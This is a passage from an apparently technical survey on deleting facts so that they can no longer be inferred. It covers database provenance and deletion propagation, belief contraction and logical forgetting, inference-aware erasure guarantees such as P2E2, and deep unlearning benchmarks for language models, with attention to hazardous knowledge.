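The true-or-false calculation treats the first four rows as equally bad, although the office has made the target much harder to derive in some of them. That difference could matter a great deal for hazardous knowledge, because a developer may be unable to prevent people from deriving a dangerous fact but may still be able to make it take months longer.

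The table also shows why nobody can value a fact without considering which others remain. While t0 is present, deleting any of the other four does not change the effort. Once t0 is gone, deleting b adds three hours and deleting a adds seven. Deleting c alone adds nothing, because the derivation through b takes less effort.

This measure of effort is crude. It assumes that applying a rule takes no time, which is reasonable for finding Susan's city but not for working out a chemical synthesis. A developer could fix this by treating each rule as another fact, with its own symbol and hours. The measure also counts a fact's hours twice if a derivation uses the fact twice, even if the person only has to look it up once. Someone also still has to supply the hours for each fact.

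### Rules that feed into themselves

A rule is recursive when its output can serve as input to the same rule. Recursion lets Datalog follow chains of any length, for instance from a building to its district, city, state and country, without a separate rule for each number of steps.

It also allows circular derivations. Suppose the office records, as fact h, that Susan and Tom live together, and adds the rule that people who live together live in the same city. Tom's city now follows from Susan's, Susan's follows from Tom's, and so on without end. If P is the old polynomial, t0 + ab + ac + d, the new expression for the target is

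P + h²P + h⁴P + …

Green and colleagues therefore replace polynomials with formal power series, which can have infinitely many terms. The number of derivations is now infinite, but the other calculations give the same results as before. Each longer derivation contains an original one plus a detour through Tom, so it adds no witness and can't reduce the effort. The two minimal deletion sets also stay the same.

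A deletion procedure can still fail when derived facts support each other in a circle. Suppose the office had saved both people's cities as derived facts, and after the deletion checked only whether each still had some support. Both would pass because each would support the other, even though no stored fact supported either. The formal definition excludes this because every derivation must start from stored facts.

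Researchers have not agreed on one definition of provenance with recursion. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues, 2022) compares several. Some count every derivation, while others count only the shallowest ones, or only those in which no fact helps to derive itself. One of the paper's examples shows why indirect derivations matter. Deriving a conclusion from one stored fact has a cost of 10, but deriving it through a recursive chain of lower-cost facts has a cost of only 3.

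Recursion also makes it harder to determine which facts matter. A stored fact counts as a cause of a result if deleting it would remove the result once certain other facts were gone. For example, b is a cause because deleting it removes the result once t0, c and d are gone. *Causes for Query Answers from Databases* (2016) shows that deciding whether a fact is a cause is NP-complete for Datalog but tractable for queries without recursion, with difficulty measured by the size of the data while the rules stay fixed. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input.

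### Choosing which facts to delete

Deletion propagation is the problem of removing a result from a view by deleting rows from the tables behind it. Let D be the stored facts, Q the query, Q(D) the view and t the result to remove. The task is to find a deletion set Γ such that t is not in Q(D \ Γ), while doing as little damage as possible. There are two usual measures of damage:

- Source side effects are the stored facts that have to go, so the aim is to minimise |Γ|.
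- View side effects are the other results that disappear, so the aim is to minimise |Q(D)| − |Q(D \ Γ)|.

For Susan, deleting {t0, d, a} has the smallest source side effects, since it removes three rows. Deleting {t0, d, b, c} has the smallest view side effects, because no one else's city disappears.

The options are easy to see with five facts. For larger cases, *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2002) shows that the difficulty depends on which operations the query combines. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time if the query uses only selection, projection and union, or only selection and join. Both are NP-hard if the query can combine join with projection or join with union.

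In one example, a table lists which users belong to which groups, and another lists which groups can open which files. A view combines them to show which users can open which files. An administrator wants to stop one user from opening one file by only deleting rows, without changing anyone's other access. Each group that connects the user to the file is a witness, and the administrator can break it by removing either the user from the group or the file from the group's list. Either change may cut off other access. For this type of query, even deciding whether any set of deletions can remove the target access without side effects is NP-hard.

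If a target has twenty witnesses of two facts each, and no two witnesses share a fact, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal deletion sets. Each set contains twenty facts, so we can't choose between them by size, but they may have very different effects on other results.

Finding the fewest facts to delete is difficult for another reason. It is a version of the hitting set problem, in which the goal is to find the smallest group of elements that includes at least one from each set in a collection. Here the sets are the witnesses and the elements are facts. Repeatedly picking the fact that appears in the most remaining witnesses always produces a deletion set, which is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem size. No such guarantee is possible for view side effects, because when the minimum is zero, an algorithm that came within any factor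 of it would have to find a deletion with no side effects.

Some common cases are much easier. Buneman and colleagues consider queries that join tables in a chain, so that each table shares columns only with its neighbours. Each path through matching rows from one end of the chain to the other is a witness, so the smallest deletion set is the smallest set of rows that breaks every path. Standard algorithms find it quickly. In Susan's case, the paths through b and c both pass through a, while t0 and d lie on separate paths, so deleting t0, a and d is enough.

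Later papers drew the boundary between easy and hard queries more precisely. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015) shows that, for queries that use each table only once, the pattern of shared columns determines the difficulty. The hard pattern for source side effects is a "triad", roughly three tables in which any two are linked by a path that avoids the third. *Aggregated Deletion Propagation for Counting Conjunctive Query Answers* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) studies the task of removing at least k results, regardless of which ones. Some queries for which it is easy to remove the whole answer become hard in this version.

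Deletion may also be easier in real databases than the worst cases suggest. Most joins match rows on a key, a column or group of columns that uniquely identifies each row. Buneman and colleagues point out that for such queries a system can quickly decide whether a deletion without side effects exists. In *Annotation propagation revisited for key preserving views*, Cong, Fan and Geerts (2006) proposed a condition on views that makes use of this.

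### One program for many kinds of deletion

Researchers used to write a separate algorithm for each version of deletion propagation. In *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?*, Makhija and Gatterbauer (2024) replace these with one method that covers every version then known and some new ones. The user can specify results to delete, results to preserve, views that should lose as little as possible and views that should lose as much as possible. The results to delete resemble a forget set and the results to preserve resemble a retain set, except that both consist of derived facts instead of training examples.

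Their method turns the request into an integer linear program, which asks for whole numbers that minimise a weighted sum while satisfying a list of inequalities. Each stored fact gets a variable X, which is 1 if the system deletes the fact and 0 if it keeps it. For the fewest deletions in Susan's case, the program amounts to

minimise X(t0) + X(a) + X(b) + X(c) + X(d)

subject to X(t0) ≥ 1, X(a) + X(b) ≥ 1, X(a) + X(c) ≥ 1 and X(d) ≥ 1

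Each witness has one inequality, which forces the program to delete at least one fact from that witness. The minimum is 3 deletions (t0, a and d). To protect the neighbours, the office can add a variable for each of their cities, require that variable to be 1 whenever X(a) is 1, and minimise the sum of these variables instead. The program then keeps a and deletes t0, b, c and d. The full method also has variables for the derivations, with inequalities that keep them consistent with the facts and results.

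Integer programs are NP-hard in general, so writing the problem as one does not make it easy to solve. But if the variables can take fractional values, the program becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. When the best fractional solution is no better than the best whole-number one, standard software can solve the integer program efficiently too. Makhija and Gatterbauer proved that the two solutions are equally good for all previously known polynomial-time cases among queries that use each table once. They conjecture that their method handles every polynomial-time case efficiently.

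Suppose the office has only a, b and c, and wants to delete as much as possible while keeping the target derivable. It can delete b or c, but not both, and it can't delete a, so the maximum is one fact. A naive fractional program can delete half of each fact, for a total of 1.5, because it treats both derivations as half intact and adds the halves together. To make these two solutions match, Makhija and Gatterbauer add an inequality that accounts for a's role in both derivations. In one experiment, this change reduced the solving time from over three hours to under 20 seconds.

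They also tested a mixed request on data about more than 500,000 flights by 17 airlines in January 2019. Each airline had to cut 2% of its costs and keep its most popular connections, while losing as few other direct or one-stop connections as possible. The data had no costs, so they were assigned at random. The program solved most of these cases in well under a minute. On random data, it was about 20 times slower than specialised algorithms for view side effects but 100 to 1,000 times faster on two other problems.

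These results make finding a good deletion set look practical for many databases. They depend on the list of derivations, which the system gets by running the query without dropping any columns. The method applies only to queries without recursion.

### Giving up a sentence and forgetting a term

Logicians reached a very similar construction when they asked how a reasoner should stop believing something. In belief revision, the branch of logic that studies changes of belief, contraction means giving up a sentence so that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it. Removing only the sentence itself fails for the same reason that deleting t0 fails.

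Hansson proposed a solution in 1994 called kernel contraction. As *Local Diagnosis* sets out the definition, a set X is a kernel of a sentence α in a collection of beliefs B if

- X is part of B,
- X implies α, and
- no smaller part of X implies α.

An incision function selects at least one sentence from every kernel. The reasoner gives up the selected sentences, and the remaining sentences do not imply α. A kernel corresponds to a witness, and the selected sentences correspond to a deletion set. Unlike a minimal deletion set, an incision may remove more than necessary.

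A belief base differs in that it can contain rules as well as facts. The kernel that includes Susan's tenancy also includes the rule that people live in the city where their building is. A reasoner could give up this rule and keep a, b and c. Removing the rule alone would break both derivations through Elm Court, but the reasoner could then no longer use it to infer which city the tenants of any other building live in.

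Another difference appears when the beliefs form a belief set, which is deductively closed, meaning it already contains everything that follows from it. *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) extends Hansson's method to belief sets by making the cuts and then adding back everything that follows from the remaining sentences. In a belief set, "Susan lives in Elm Court" is a member in its own right, so giving up b and c is not enough. The same thing happens in a database that stores its conclusions. If the office has stored that conclusion as fact e, the polynomial gains the product ae, and deleting {t0, d, b, c} no longer removes the target.

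Logical forgetting is a different operation. Contraction gives up one sentence but allows the reasoner to keep using the words in it. Forgetting removes a term from the language, along with everything that can only be said by using it, and keeps every consequence that doesn't mention the term. In simple propositional logic, where p is the term to forget and T is the conjunction of everything the reasoner believes, the result is

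T with p replaced by "true", or T with p replaced by "false"

Suppose a reasoner believes three things: Susan lives in Elm Court (r), if she lives in Elm Court she lives in Philadelphia (r → p), and if she lives in Philadelphia she lives in Pennsylvania (p → q). Together these imply that she lives in Philadelphia (p) and in Pennsylvania (q). To contract by p, the reasoner must give up r or r → p, and in either case can no longer derive q. The reasoner may keep p → q, even though it mentions Philadelphia.

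Forgetting p gives a different result. Replacing p with "true" leaves r and q. Replacing it with "false" leaves a contradiction, because r is true and r → p would then require r to be false. The result is therefore r and q, which means that Susan lives in Elm Court and in Pennsylvania. Both sentences about Philadelphia are gone, including the harmless p → q, but the conclusion that Susan lives in Pennsylvania remains, even though the reasoner originally derived it from her living in Philadelphia.

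After forgetting, the reasoner still believes r, so anyone who supplies the rule r → p can derive Susan's city again. Supplying that rule would not help after a contraction that gives up r. Forgetting also applies to a term rather than its meaning, so if the reasoner had a second term for Philadelphia and believed the two were equivalent, it could forget one and still state the fact with the other.

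Forgetting a term resembles removing a whole concept, because it affects every statement about the subject, harmful or not. Contraction is closer to what language model researchers call deep unlearning, which removes a fact so that the facts the model keeps no longer imply it.

### What the theory assumes

Provenance can give exact answers because someone has already listed the facts, written the rules and chosen the query.

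The polynomial covers only facts in the tables. *PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) explains missing answers under the closed-world assumption, which means that a fact that isn't in the database counts as false. That works for a company's payroll, but people who consult the housing office's database may know things it doesn't contain. For example, anyone with a map can find Elm Court, so deleting fact a would hardly hide Susan's city. The theory can handle this if the office marks a as a fact it can't remove, which leaves {t0, d, b, c} as the only minimal deletion set. If outsiders also know about Susan's tenancy, no deletion set exists.

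Missing rules cause a similar problem. Suppose another row records that Susan has served on a jury in Philadelphia County, where jurors must be residents. The city and the county cover the same area, but if nobody has written a rule saying so, the record doesn't appear in the target's polynomial. Even if the office deleted every witness it knew about, a reader who knew the local geography could still deduce where Susan lives. A merely probable inference isn't a derivation under the rules, so it doesn't appear in the polynomial either.

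The deletion methods above also assume that queries are monotone, meaning that deleting facts can remove results but never add any. Rules with exceptions break this assumption. Suppose a database derives that a tenant lives in a building unless it has a record that the tenant moved out. Deleting the record that Susan moved out of Elm Court would then make the database derive that she lives there. Lee and colleagues extend provenance to such rules by tracking which facts must be absent for a result to hold, as well as which must be present.

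Finally, the office has to choose a query that expresses what it wants to hide, since the theory gives a correct answer for whichever query it chooses. If the target is the city Susan lives in, {t0, d, a} is a correct deletion set. But this leaves b and c in place, so the database still shows that she lives in Elm Court, which most people would consider more sensitive. If the target is her building instead, the polynomial is b + c, the only minimal deletion set is {b, c}, and her city can still be derived from t0 and d.

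## Deletion that limits what can still be inferred

Someone can still make a good guess at a fact after it and enough of the facts that imply it have been deleted. Retraining a model without a record has the same weakness, because people may be able to infer the deleted information from other records, as *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out. Some researchers therefore define deletion by what an observer can still infer afterwards, rather than by which facts were removed.

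*A Semantic Hierarchy for Erasure Policies* (2011) describes a ticket machine that charges a passenger's card and then overwrites the card number. If the machine's log keeps the last four digits, anyone who reads it can narrow down the deleted number by a factor of 10,000. Related values in a database can reveal much more. In *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022), Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues blanked out the home-state column in a synthetic table of tax records, and HoloClean, a program that repairs faulty data, used the rest of the table to restore the correct state every time.

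Full deniability is a strict standard designed for hiding data from some of a database's users. Under this standard, any new knowledge about a hidden value counts as a leak, even if it only rules out one possibility. If applied to deletion, it would count conclusions as leaks even if people could already draw them before the value was stored.

### No more than before the value arrived

*Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) defines a less demanding baseline called pre-insertion post-erasure equivalence, or P2E2. After a deletion, the database must not let anyone infer more about the deleted value than it did before the value was stored.

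Their example is a table with a name, a city and a telephone area code. The only rule is that if the city is Irvine, the area code is 714 or 949. Alice's row ends up with both Irvine and 949, and she asks the company to delete the area code. What else must be deleted depends on which value was added first.

| | Area code arrived first | City arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| Row just before the area code arrived | Alice, blank, blank | Alice, Irvine, blank |
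| What the rule then revealed about the area code | Nothing | 714 or 949 |
| Row before the deletion | Alice, Irvine, 949 | Alice, Irvine, 949 |
| Must the city go too? | Yes | No |
| Row after the deletion | Alice, blank, blank | Alice, Irvine, blank |

The rows are identical before the deletion, so the current data alone isn't enough to determine what to delete. The system also needs the arrival time of each value.

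For the formal definition, let c be the cell to delete, meaning one value in one row, and let v be its value. Let dep(c | D) be the set of dependencies through which someone could infer something about c in database D. P2E2 holds if

dep(c | D_after with c set back to v) ⊆ dep(c | D_before)

D_before is the database when the value v arrived, and D_after is the database just after the deletion. The formula puts v back only for the comparison, because dep counts a dependency only when all its cells hold values. The condition requires every remaining dependency to have existed already when v arrived.

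The retraining standard, as Yoon and colleagues state it, would instead compare the result with a database that received the city but never the area code, so the city could stay in both cases. P2E2 can therefore give Alice more privacy than she would have had by never entering her area code. But when the city came first, an observer can still narrow the area code down to two possibilities.

### Rules that relate values

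A Datalog rule specifies exactly which facts follow from which others. Chakraborty and colleagues use relational dependency rules, which specify only that certain values are related. Each rule identifies a cell and the cells it depends on, and includes a database query that selects the records the rule applies to. On a social media site, for example, a person's last known location depends on the location of their latest post if the post is more recent than their phone's last location report.

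These rules can cover correlations as well as strict constraints. The housing office could use one to record that Susan's local telephone number is a clue to her city, which its Datalog rules couldn't express. Inference can also run in either direction. The likes on each post determine a person's total likes, and someone who knows the total and the likes on all but one post can work out the likes on the remaining post.

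Rules can also form chains. A post's location is a clue to the person's last known location, which is a clue to their phone's location. The system has to follow these chains, because deleting a cell in the middle may achieve little if people can still infer it from other cells.

The system can ignore any dependency whose cells were all in place before the target arrived. For each of the others, it must delete at least one cell besides the target. Each cell has a weight, and the aim is to minimize the total weight of the deleted cells. Like finding a smallest deletion set, this is NP-hard. The researchers offer an exact method based on integer programming, one that uses fewer resources and is exact when the rules contain no cycles, and a greedy one that is faster but can give poor results. Totals and other computed values don't have to stay deleted, since the system can recompute them from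 the remaining data.

### The cost in extra deletions

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the methods on five datasets, deleting 100 random cells for each type of stored value in the rules. The table shows the average number of extra cells deleted along with each one. For comparison, it also gives the size of the smallest set that breaks every dependency regardless of when the data arrived, and the total number of related cells.

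| Dataset | Rules | P2E2 | Smallest set, ignoring arrival times | All related cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 11 | 0.29 | 321.1 | 837.21 |
| Synthetic tax records | 10 | 4.07 | 4.07 | 6.93 |
| Campus sensors (SmartBench) | 5 | 5.43 | 1,021.8 | 1,021.8 |
| Conference papers (HotCRP) | 3 | 3.78 | 74.5 | 815.0 |
| Customer orders (TPC-H) | 6 | 17.63 | 722.2 | 722.2 |

The P2E2 figures are low enough for practical use. For the conference and order data, they hardly count as extra, because the rules follow links between tables and ordinary databases can already delete linked records together.

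But most of the reduction comes from ignoring older data. On the sensor data, choosing the smallest set made no difference by itself, while exempting dependencies that already existed reduced the number from 1,021.8 to 5.43. In the tax data, all of a person's values arrived together, so there was nothing to exempt and P2E2 did no better than choosing the smallest set. A developer who also wanted to block inferences from older data would face numbers closer to those in the last two columns.

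### What remains and what the deletions reveal

The same group later considered everything an observer might see, in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026). Their example is a company's staff records, from which someone wants to delete the salary band of employee e5.

| Employee | Team | Title | Level | Manager | Location | Salary band |
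|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Ads | SWE | L4 | m10 | NYC | B4 |
| e2 | Ads | SWE | L4 | m10 | NYC | B4 |
| e3 | Ads | SWE | L5 | m10 | NYC | B5 |
| e4 | Infra | SRE | L4 | m12 | SEA | B4 |
| e5 | Ads | SWE | L4 | m10 | NYC | B4 |

Three dependencies connect the columns:

- Team and title are clues to the salary band, because each team has standard pay for each kind of job.
- Level is a clue to the salary band, because each level has a narrow range of pay.
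- Manager is a clue to level, because each manager supervises a limited range of levels.

With e5's band deleted, a reader can still infer it from the level, since the other three employees at L4 are all in B4. If the company deletes the level too, the manager listed for e5 still suggests L4 or L5, and therefore B4 or B5. Team and title together suggest the same two bands. To block all these inferences, the company would have to delete e5's level, manager, and either team or title, which is three of the five values left in the row besides the employee number.

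The researchers call the data that remains visible after a deletion the residual state, V. It includes the tables, published totals and other computed results. Residual-state leakage is whatever V reveals about the deleted value. P2E2 addresses only this kind of leakage.

The deletion pattern, P, is what deletion reveals, such as which extra cells disappeared or how many. Suppose team and title predict pay only in bands B3 and above, and the system deletes them only in those cases. An observer who sees that they are missing can conclude that e5's band is probably at least B3. The Irvine rule could cause the same problem. If no other city had such a rule, and the system deleted a city only where the rule applied, an observer could infer that a missing city was Irvine and that the area code was therefore 714 or 949.

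Pappachan and colleagues had already noticed this problem. In their example, Bobby wants to hide that he lives in California. He has the same postal code as Danny, and people with the same code live in the same state, so the system hides Danny's postal code. An observer who knows why it is missing can infer that the two codes match and read Bobby's state from Danny's record. They avoid this by assuming that observers can't tell which cells are sensitive, which is hard to guarantee once the method is public or someone has an old copy of the data.

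### Limiting the change in belief

An observer starts with a prior, π, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the deleted cell. After seeing V and P, the observer updates this to a posterior, π′. Chakraborty and colleagues propose limiting the change from π to π′, because a limit on π′ itself would often be impossible to meet. For example, deleting e5's salary band won't make a colleague who was already 95% sure of it any less sure.

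They don't commit to one formula, but point to differential privacy as a model. A limit in that style could require, for every possible value v,

e^(−ε) · π(v) ≤ π′(v) ≤ e^ε · π(v)

Suppose there are five salary bands, B1 to B5, and the observer initially gives each a 20% probability. If the observer can tell from the deletion pattern that the band is at least B3, the probability of each remaining band rises to about 33%. That rise alone requires an ε of at least 0.51. The probabilities of B1 and B2 fall to zero, which no finite ε allows.

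A limit of this kind could let the company delete less by keeping some weak clues, in return for a small, controlled leak. It would also need weighted rules, whereas P2E2 either counts a dependency fully or leaves it out. Leaving out every weak dependency is risky. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Susan lives in Philadelphia, and five independent clues each double the odds, the probability rises to 78%. The researchers reviewed existing deletion systems and found none that controlled the deletion pattern and none that used weighted rules, so the belief limit is still a proposal.

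### Rules that nobody declared

All these guarantees depend on a list of dependencies. Let Σ be the dependencies that the system knows about and Σ* all those that really hold in the data. Chakraborty and colleagues propose guarantees of the form

Leak(V, P; Σ*) ≤ Leak(V, P; Σ) + Slack(V, P; Σ* \ Σ)

The system limits leakage that occurs through known dependencies. The slack is the possible leakage through unknown dependencies, which the company must either bound by another argument or report as a remaining risk.

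The inequality makes the gap explicit but doesn't close it, because nobody can calculate the slack without knowing something about the undeclared rules. The slack must also cover inferences that combine declared and undeclared rules. For example, Susan's jury record reveals her city only to someone who knows both the rule about where jurors live, which the housing office may have declared, and the undeclared rule that the county and the city cover the same area.

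Language models create additional ways to recover deleted information. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) studies models that look up facts in an external store, where deleting an entry should delete the fact. In one test on sport, the model still gave the answer for 2 of 100 facts after the researchers deleted the entries, because its weights also held the information.

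In their 2025 paper, Chakraborty and colleagues reply that companies often already have the necessary rules in their business logic or data-cleaning tools, that programs can discover more, and that privacy law requires only reasonable measures. This defence is fair for a company handling an ordinary deletion request, but weaker for hazardous knowledge, where the person looking for an undeclared path may be an expert with plenty of time. The experiments used between three and eleven rules per dataset, far fewer than would be needed to describe how the facts of chemistry relate to one another.

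### Old knowledge and new data

P2E2 also permits any inference that was possible before the target arrived. This makes sense for Alice, who can't expect the company to hide what it revealed before she gave it her area code. But a textbook in the collection might already make a dangerous laboratory step easy to infer. A developer who later added a paper describing that step, then deleted the paper, could leave the textbook alone. The guarantee would limit only what the paper had added, which is similar to judging a model by what it adds to public information.

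The baseline also requires knowing when the information was added. A database can record this for each value, but a language model trained on text in random order has no meaningful state from before it learned a fact. A developer could choose a substitute, such as the model before a later round of training, but that choice would determine which inferences were acceptable.

New data can undo a deletion that was correct at the time. If the company deletes Alice's area code while her city is blank, and she later enters Irvine, anyone can again narrow the code down to two. Or suppose the company hides e5's salary band but keeps the level, which is a weak clue to the band. If it then hires fifty more people at L4 and puts them all in B4, the level becomes a strong clue.

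Chakraborty and colleagues therefore argue that the system must maintain an erasure over time. New data may raise or lower the risk, and a better predictive model may raise it even if the data stays the same. Databases can already keep query results up to date, but their methods for doing so check only whether a result is correct and don't measure how much it reveals. The researchers suggest tracking the strength of inferences and repairing a deletion when its guarantee no longer holds, but leave how to do this as an open problem.

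### A world in which the data never arrived

Cryptographers had already defined deletion by comparing two worlds. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, consider a data collector, a person who requests deletion, and everyone else, whom they call the environment. In the real world, the person sends data and later has it deleted. In the ideal world, the person never contacts the collector. The collector complies if nobody can tell the two worlds apart from its memory and everything the environment has seen:

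|Pr[T(memory, view) = 1 in the real world] − Pr[T(memory, view) = 1 in the ideal world]| ≤ ε(λ)

T is any test that outputs 1 or 0, and ε(λ) is an amount that becomes negligible as the security setting λ increases.

This demanding standard covers even the layout of the collector's memory, because a gap in storage can reveal that a file used to be there. The collector must also remove or correct information derived from the deleted data, a requirement that Garg and colleagues think goes beyond the GDPR. It can't show the data to anyone else before the deletion either, because the environment's view would then differ between the two worlds.

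Garg and colleagues' definition restricts how deleted data may influence other stored data. Suppose a user registers under a real name, which the collector turns into a pseudonym with a secret function. The user then opens a second account, using the pseudonym as the username, and later deletes the first. The collector still holds the username and could reverse the function to recover the real name, but it can't know that the accounts are connected. Garg and colleagues considered it unreasonable to blame the collector for this. They therefore don't let the person pass messages to the environment, and they require the person to delete everything they sent. As a result, the deleted data can't influence any other stored data unless the person deletes that too.

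Later definitions relaxed the secrecy requirement. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, point out that a collector violates the 2020 definition if it leaks a single bit to the environment, so social networks and messaging services can't satisfy it. They require only that someone could reproduce the collector's memory from what the environment has seen, so the collector retains nothing about the person that others haven't already learned. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, let the collector's memory depend on deleted data only through the data's earlier effects on other people. If Alice deletes a post from a public noticeboard after Bob has copied it into his own post, Bob's copy can stay.

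Machine learning researchers have made similar choices about the observer. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) notes that the usual definition implicitly allows for an attacker who knows all the remaining training data. It proposes considering only what an attacker could obtain from the system after deletion, namely the model and any samples still stored. The 2026 paper on undeleted data by Cohen and colleagues protects the people whose data remains. It requires that an attacker who has seen the original model and then requests deletions learn nothing more about the remaining data than the original model and the deleted values already revealed.

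A published laboratory method is much more like Alice's noticeboard post than a private file, because other scientists restate it, test it and build on it. A language model may learn the method mostly from their work. Garg and colleagues exclude this kind of influence from their definition, and under the two weaker definitions, the other scientists' texts could stay.

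## Removing a fact together with what implies it in language models

Deep unlearning, a term researchers introduced in 2024, amounts to finding a deletion set in a language model instead of a database. It counts every fact the model still holds, wherever the model learned it, including facts from other scientists' writing. Unlike a clerk who chooses which database rows to delete, a developer adjusts the model's weights and then has to question the model to find out which facts it has lost.

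### Outside the deductive closure

Let K be the facts that a model holds, R a set of rules, and k the target. The deductive closure, Ω(K, R), contains K and everything that follows from it, however many times the rules have to apply. If U is the set of facts that the model loses, the unlearning is deep when

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Superficial unlearning removes k itself but leaves k in the closure of the remaining facts. If a model held the housing office's five facts about Susan and lost only t0, her city would still follow from her voter registration (d), or from the location of Elm Court (a) combined with either her tenancy (b) or her parking permit (c).

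A minimal deep unlearning set is the counterpart of a minimal deletion set, so Susan's case has two, {t0, d, a} and {t0, d, b, c}. The researchers who proposed the definition find such sets with a randomised search:

1. Put the target on a list of facts to remove.
2. For each fact on the list, find every way to derive it in one step from facts in the closure. If none of the premises is on the list yet, add one of them at random.
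3. Repeat this for the newly added facts until the list breaks every derivation of everything on it.
4. Drop the facts that the model never held and could only derive.
5. Put back, one at a time, any fact whose return doesn't make the target derivable again.

In Susan's case, the derivation through Elm Court has two premises, that the building is in Philadelphia and that Susan lives in it. If the search picks the first, it ends with {t0, d, a}. If it picks the second, it must also break both derivations of that premise, and it ends with {t0, d, b, c}. Running the search many times therefore gives different sets. On the researchers' own data, it found between 6 and 17 sets for more than half of the targets, though it can miss some.

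### A score that rewards unfinished work

The original version of the benchmark scored a method by recall, which is the largest share of any minimal set M that the model has lost:

Recall = max over M of |U ∩ M| / |M|

Accuracy measures the damage. If M* is the minimal set that gave the highest recall, accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model still holds:

Accuracy = |(K \ M*) \ U| / |K \ M*|

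Suppose a model loses t0, d and b. These include two of the three facts in {t0, d, a} and three of the four in {t0, d, b, c}, so recall is 0.75. Accuracy is perfect because the model has lost nothing outside the larger set. But it still retains a and c, which together place Susan in Philadelphia.

In general, the target becomes underivable only when the model has lost every fact in at least one minimal set, because losing only part of a minimal set isn't enough to block it. Recall reaches 1 exactly when this happens. Any lower recall, even 0.9 on a set of ten facts, means that someone can still deduce the target, unless the search overlooked a minimal set that the model has lost.

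Recall also doesn't reliably show how much harder the target has become to derive. The table uses the same hours as before for finding each of Susan's facts, and adds Success-DU, a metric from the revised version of the benchmark. Success-DU is 1 if the target lies outside the deductive closure of the remaining facts and 0 otherwise.

| Facts lost | Recall | Success-DU | Least effort to derive the target, in hours |
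|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | 0.33 | 0 | 3 |
| t0, d | 0.67 | 0 | 3 |
| t0, a | 0.67 | 0 | 10 |
| t0, d, b | 0.75 | 0 | 6 |
| t0, d, a | 1 | 1 | Infinite |

Losing t0, d and b gives a higher recall than losing t0 and a, even though it leaves the easier derivation in place. Success-DU avoids this false credit by applying the definition directly, but it treats three hours and ten hours as the same failure. The revised benchmark reports both recall and Success-DU.

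Accuracy also has a gap, because it counts only facts that the model held outright. Losing fact a does not lower the score when a belongs to M*, and the score would leave out the 199 other tenants whose cities follow only from the location of Elm Court.

### The first experiments

The first test dataset, EDU-RELAT, contains 400 facts about family relationships among fictitious people, 300 facts about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. The invented lives follow realistic patterns. Children are usually born in the same state as a parent, and people have jobs that suit the period, such as stenographer and television repairman.

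The researchers trained four models on these facts until the models had memorised them, and then tried to make each one forget 55 family facts, one at a time. They compared four methods:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the target, so that the model becomes less likely to produce it.
- NPO does much the same but keeps the model from drifting too far from the original.
- The task vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the target, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction.
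- The method called Who's Harry Potter also overtrains a copy, but uses it to lower the probability of the words that the copy has come to favour.

Each method has a setting that controls how strongly it unlearns. The table shows the average accuracy that remained once the researchers had made the unlearning strong enough for recall to reach 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
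|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

When recall had to be at least 0.8, no method kept 80% of the other facts, and even a 20% loss would mean forgetting about 140 facts to remove one. When accuracy had to be at least 0.8 instead, the best average recall was 0.75. These figures overstate how well the methods work, because the target can still be derived at a recall of 0.8.

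But the test was also hard to pass, because the methods received only the target and not the facts that implied it. They could remove those supporting facts only by accident, when the damage from removing the target spread to them. Gradient ascent could make a model forget the target alone without much loss. Removing the supporting facts as well could mean removing more than ten facts, and the damage fell mostly on related knowledge. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts.

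These models are small and old by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The larger ones did somewhat better, perhaps because they better captured the relations between the facts. The revised benchmark added real facts with one-step deductions, taken from MQuAKE, and a new synthetic set with multi-step deductions, called Eval-DU. The methods still either failed to unlearn deeply or removed too many unrelated facts.

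Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri extended Eval-DU and found that unlearning is harder when a fact to forget and a fact to keep appear in the same passage of training text. This is usually the case for hazardous knowledge, since dangerous details in a textbook usually appear among harmless ones.

### Facts held with more or less confidence

Under the 2024 definition, a model either holds a fact or doesn't, and the only deductions that count are those covered by a written rule. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) relaxed both assumptions. They represent the facts surrounding a target as a knowledge graph, in which entities such as people and places are points and each fact is a link between two of them. Each fact has a confidence score, calibrated so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

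A stronger language model, acting as a judge, then takes the facts that the tested model still holds, with their confidence scores, and rates how well they support the target. Comparing the ratings before and after unlearning shows how much support was lost. Wei and colleagues checked the judge's ratings against human ones and concluded that the usual tests overestimate how much models forget.

A judge can recognise an inference that nobody wrote a rule for, including one that is only probable. Rules like EDU-RELAT's miss Susan's job, library card and local telephone number, but a judge could reasonably find that these suggest Philadelphia. However, two people applying the same definition may get different answers, because the result depends on which judge they use and how they instruct it.

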